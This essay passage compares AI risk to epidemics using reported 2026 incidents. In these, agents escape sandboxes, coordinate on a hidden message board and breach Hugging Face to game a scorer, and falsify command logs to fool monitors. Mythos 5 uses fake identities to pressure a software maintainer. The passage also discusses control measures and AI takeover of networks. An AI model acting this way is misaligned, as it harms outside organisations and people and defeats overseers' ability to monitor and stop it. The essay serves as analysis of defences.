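| Some hosts inherit protection | Weakens | Copies of the same software share the same flaws |
| Survivors have time to adapt | Unknown | People adapt much faster than animals evolve, but AI also improves quickly |
| Outsiders can help | Holds for single victims | If everyone is under attack, there are no outsiders |

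Most of the evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser.) These incidents help show how well people detect and respond to an AI, but not whether an AI could cause extinction, because the agents were trying to pass tests and the harm was to computer systems.

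### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computers. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some agents got out through a flaw in a software service they shared. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They used login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

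Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers had to use unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they may have missed some activity.

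The agents were trying to get a passing score, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

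OpenAI's timeline begins well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service, and makes repairs |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume, and agents get onto the internet another way |
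| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within five days of its start. OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its own agents, and did so partly by luck. The alert on July 19 had no obvious link to Hugging Face, but staff following it up found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

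Nine days is much shorter than the two decades biologists took to recognise the global decline of frogs. But an OpenAI team had seen the first signs nearly eight weeks before July 20, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI also had records of its agents' work, which defenders facing somebody else's AI might lack.

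Other incidents took longer to come to light. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics website on June 18. Australia's prime minister made this public 98 days later and complained that OpenAI had been slow to reveal it. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked about it. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two further incidents as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Some of these delays may reflect slow disclosure rather than slow detection.

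### Does an AI run out of hosts?

A disease slows down when infected animals rarely meet healthy ones. A hostile program that searches the internet at random for vulnerable computers would slow down for much the same reason. Suppose it can check 10,000 of a million computers each hour. While 1,000 vulnerable computers remain, it finds about ten an hour, but when ten remain, it finds about one every ten hours.

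If the program has a list of vulnerable computers, it can find the last ten as easily as the first ten. The July agents pooled this kind of information on their message board, where one posted login details it had found for 14 Hugging Face users. A sick animal can pass on an infection, but it can't direct the pathogen to the remaining healthy animals.

Wijk and colleagues found that more agents joined the attack as OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11. The attack wound down after many runs ended on July 12, not because the agents had run out of targets. The researchers don't know why so many runs ended then. The number of attackers therefore depended partly on how many agents OpenAI started and how long they were allowed to run.

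A future AI might be able to keep itself running on computers it had hijacked. In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable AI swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of such computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* revisited his warning in November, after computer failures disrupted American air travel and banking. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, and the officials and companies involved reported no evidence of malicious activity, so his forecast remains untested.

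### What does an AI need from people?

Unlike a virus, which needs living hosts to reproduce, an AI needs electricity and working computers, and it can harm people far away without damaging either. Diseases are most dangerous to a species when they can persist in a reservoir, and a data centre is like a reservoir because an AI can persist there however many people it harms elsewhere.

But people also keep this reservoir going by operating power stations, repairing cooling systems and replacing broken parts. The most advanced chips come from a few factories with suppliers in many countries. If an AI could keep its electricity on but get no new chips, and 10% of its working chips failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years and a tenth after 22. Most AI systems would probably fail much sooner, because electricity grids need constant human attention. A few computers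 running on solar panels might last for years.

An AI that plans to survive therefore needs to keep some people alive for now, but nobody knows how many. It might manage with a small fraction of humanity, so its dependence on people protects the species much better than it protects any particular person. That dependence also does nothing to discourage an AI that doesn't care about its own future. In July, some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

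Dependence also lets people switch an AI off. OpenAI stopped the test while it investigated, cut off internet access and locked away the files containing the main model involved. By July 25 it had ordered a halt to all training and use of that model, although it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

This worked because OpenAI could still control the computers. By then, the agents had taken over part of its research network, and OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the takeover as a significant loss of control (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). An AI running on thousands of computers with different owners would be much harder to switch off.

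### What if it keeps looking for a way through?

Unlike a virus that cannot infect an animal, an AI that fails with one approach can try another. One example comes from *Incident Report*, published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

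In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, rejected it. The agent then created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused again. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

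The maintainer had probably never dealt with an attacker like this, since AISI had not seen an AI target real people in this way before. Ordinary caution about unfamiliar code was enough to reject the suspicious request. That is encouraging, because people can be cautious in this way without recognising a new kind of attacker, but we can't tell from one case how often other maintainers would do the same.

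Anthropic later replayed the incident from a saved point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Preventing the attack was much easier than getting the model to stop once it had started. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 13% of replays when researchers inserted a warning beforehand that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

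Persistence is still very different from aiming to kill the last survivors. The agent was trying to finish a hacking challenge, and it stopped when its time ran out. AISI couldn't establish how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a simulation. Nothing in these incidents suggests that an AI was aiming for human extinction, and RAND thought that aim was one of four things an AI would need to cause it.

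A person could give an AI an aim, though. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 of them then probed the website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. Epoch noticed and set up a way for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, along with more than 36,000 requests to a test address.

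An attacker also doesn't need to care about its victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that Hugging Face was simply a shortcut to a better test score. An AI could do terrible harm as a side effect of its task, but that harm would have to reach every refuge to cause extinction, and some people might well escape if the AI weren't trying to kill everyone.

### Could people hide?

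The Faroese quarantines of 1846 worked partly because the measles virus could not search for an unguarded path. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to isolate agents in a similar way, but the sandboxes shared a software service, which agents used to get out. In the Trajectory Labs experiment, researchers moved agents to a local copy of Epoch's website, but some recognised the copy and got back to the real site.

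Isolation can still work if it has no such gaps. A purely digital attack can't reach a backup on a disconnected hard drive, and it would also struggle to reach a remote community that grows its own food. But an AI might persuade people to act for it or gain control of machines in the physical world. Neither method was tried against a human refuge in the attacks of 2026.

An epidemic on an island usually dies out after a few months, and the quarantine can end. An AI could remain a threat for as long as it had power and working machines, so a community might have to stay isolated for years without medicines or spare parts from outside.

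### Are patches better than evolution?

In a varied population, a few animals may already have some protection when a disease arrives. Software is less varied, because millions of computers run the same programs. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, citing CBS News, reports that AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language behind about 70% of websites. An attacker who finds such a flaw first may be able to use it against many of those sites.

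The same uniformity makes repairs easier to share. A resistant frog can pass its genes only to its offspring, but a software company can send one patch to every customer. However, the patch works only where people install it. If a million computers had the flaw and 90% were patched within a week, 100,000 would still be vulnerable.

Patching is also much faster than natural selection. The rabbits at Lake Urana became far more resistant over seven annual epidemics, while OpenAI closed the route it discovered on July 5 within about a day, though agents had found another way onto the internet by July 8. Selection requires many deaths, whereas a patch can protect everyone before they come to harm. But somebody has to find the problem and fix the right thing, while selection works even if nobody understands the threat.

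Organisations can learn too. On June 27 OpenAI's staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The company now expects them to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default. Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked over a weekend, improved its alarms so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

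Laws and independent oversight tend to change more slowly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents escaped tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations as presented and says it has added safeguards.

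AI may also reduce the time available to adapt. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI makes AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. If overall progress were 1.9 times as fast, a year's worth of improvement would take just over six months. Defenders could use the better systems too, but courts and parliaments might not move any faster.

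### Who would come to help?

Hugging Face had outside help with its recovery. It worked with forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police, and OpenAI later shared what it knew. AISI and the software platform GitHub worked together to remove what Mythos 5 had left behind and warn the people it had contacted. Missionaries gave the Northern Ache similar help by nursing them through their first epidemics.

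Help is less dependable when everyone needs it at the same time, as in the Faroese farmhouse where only the daughter was well. If an AI attacked thousands of organisations at once, security specialists everywhere would be busy. If it threatened all of humanity, there would be no unaffected population elsewhere to send supplies.

Even in July, Hugging Face couldn't use other companies' AI models to analyse the attack. The models' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose files are freely available, on its own computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

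### Can people test and restrict an AI first?

People can examine an AI before they release it, an advantage frogs did not have with the chytrid fungus. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model from Anthropic, was significantly better than previous models at multi-step attack simulations. Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software.

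People can also change the AI itself, whereas frogs had no way to make their fungus milder. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

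The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A rate of 3.1% still means about 56 of the 1,800 scenarios, though we expect a lower rate in ordinary use, where the task rarely requires an escape. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Anthropic models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Some problems with an AI system appear only after its initial safety review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour safety review before using it more widely inside the company, but saw the most worrying behaviour only during that wider use. The institute therefore recommends releasing models gradually and monitoring them continuously. A disease can also behave unexpectedly after a short trial, but people usually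 can't withdraw it.

A more basic limitation of restricting who can use a model is that it does not protect the public while the model is being tested. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and Mythos 5 contacted the software maintainer during a government test. Once a developer has published a model's files, it cannot take back every copy, which helped Hugging Face but would also help an attacker.

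### Using AI to defend against AI

AI was useful at almost every stage of Hugging Face's response. An AI system that sorts security warnings first drew attention to the attack. Others then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The attackers were also conspicuous, which helped the defenders, so a quieter AI would be a better test of these defences. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a founder of the company, told a conference in Helsinki that the security team saw many attempts at once, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that this was not an ordinary human attack.

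AI can also search for past incidents that people have missed. Anthropic used its model Claude to review 9.2 million test transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the four serious incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. No team of people could read that many transcripts, so nobody can fully check the result.

Defenders can also use AI models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Mozilla has used successive Anthropic models to make its Firefox browser more secure. The remaining bugs have become fewer and harder to find with each round, yet Mythos 5.2 still did about twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of bug-finding. Mythos 5.1 had evidently missed many bugs, and an attacker with a model as good as Mythos 5.2 could look for them too. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get such a model first and quickly fix what it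 finds.

Some defences need to do only one narrow job, such as OpenAI's reviewing model, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they go ahead and can block them or ask a person. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts tested. The company also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. Neither safeguard was active in the July test, and both results are OpenAI's own, produced with hindsight.

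A narrow system can be safer than a general one because it needs few powers. A program that only approves or rejects actions doesn't need to browse the internet or write code. A narrow system is also easier to test, since its designers know its job. But it can make crude mistakes, as the safety filters did when they locked Hugging Face out, and it may miss unfamiliar attacks.

An attacker might also deceive it. Some of the July agents worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale fakery of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but they could also fool a security monitor that trusts the same records. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack might be the last major warning people get.

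Several defences are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three monitors each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If all three rely on the same falsified log, 20% may still get through. OpenAI now recommends independent layers of protection for this reason. A human maintainer who reads the code itself could be one of those layers, because changing a log would not make malicious code look harmless.
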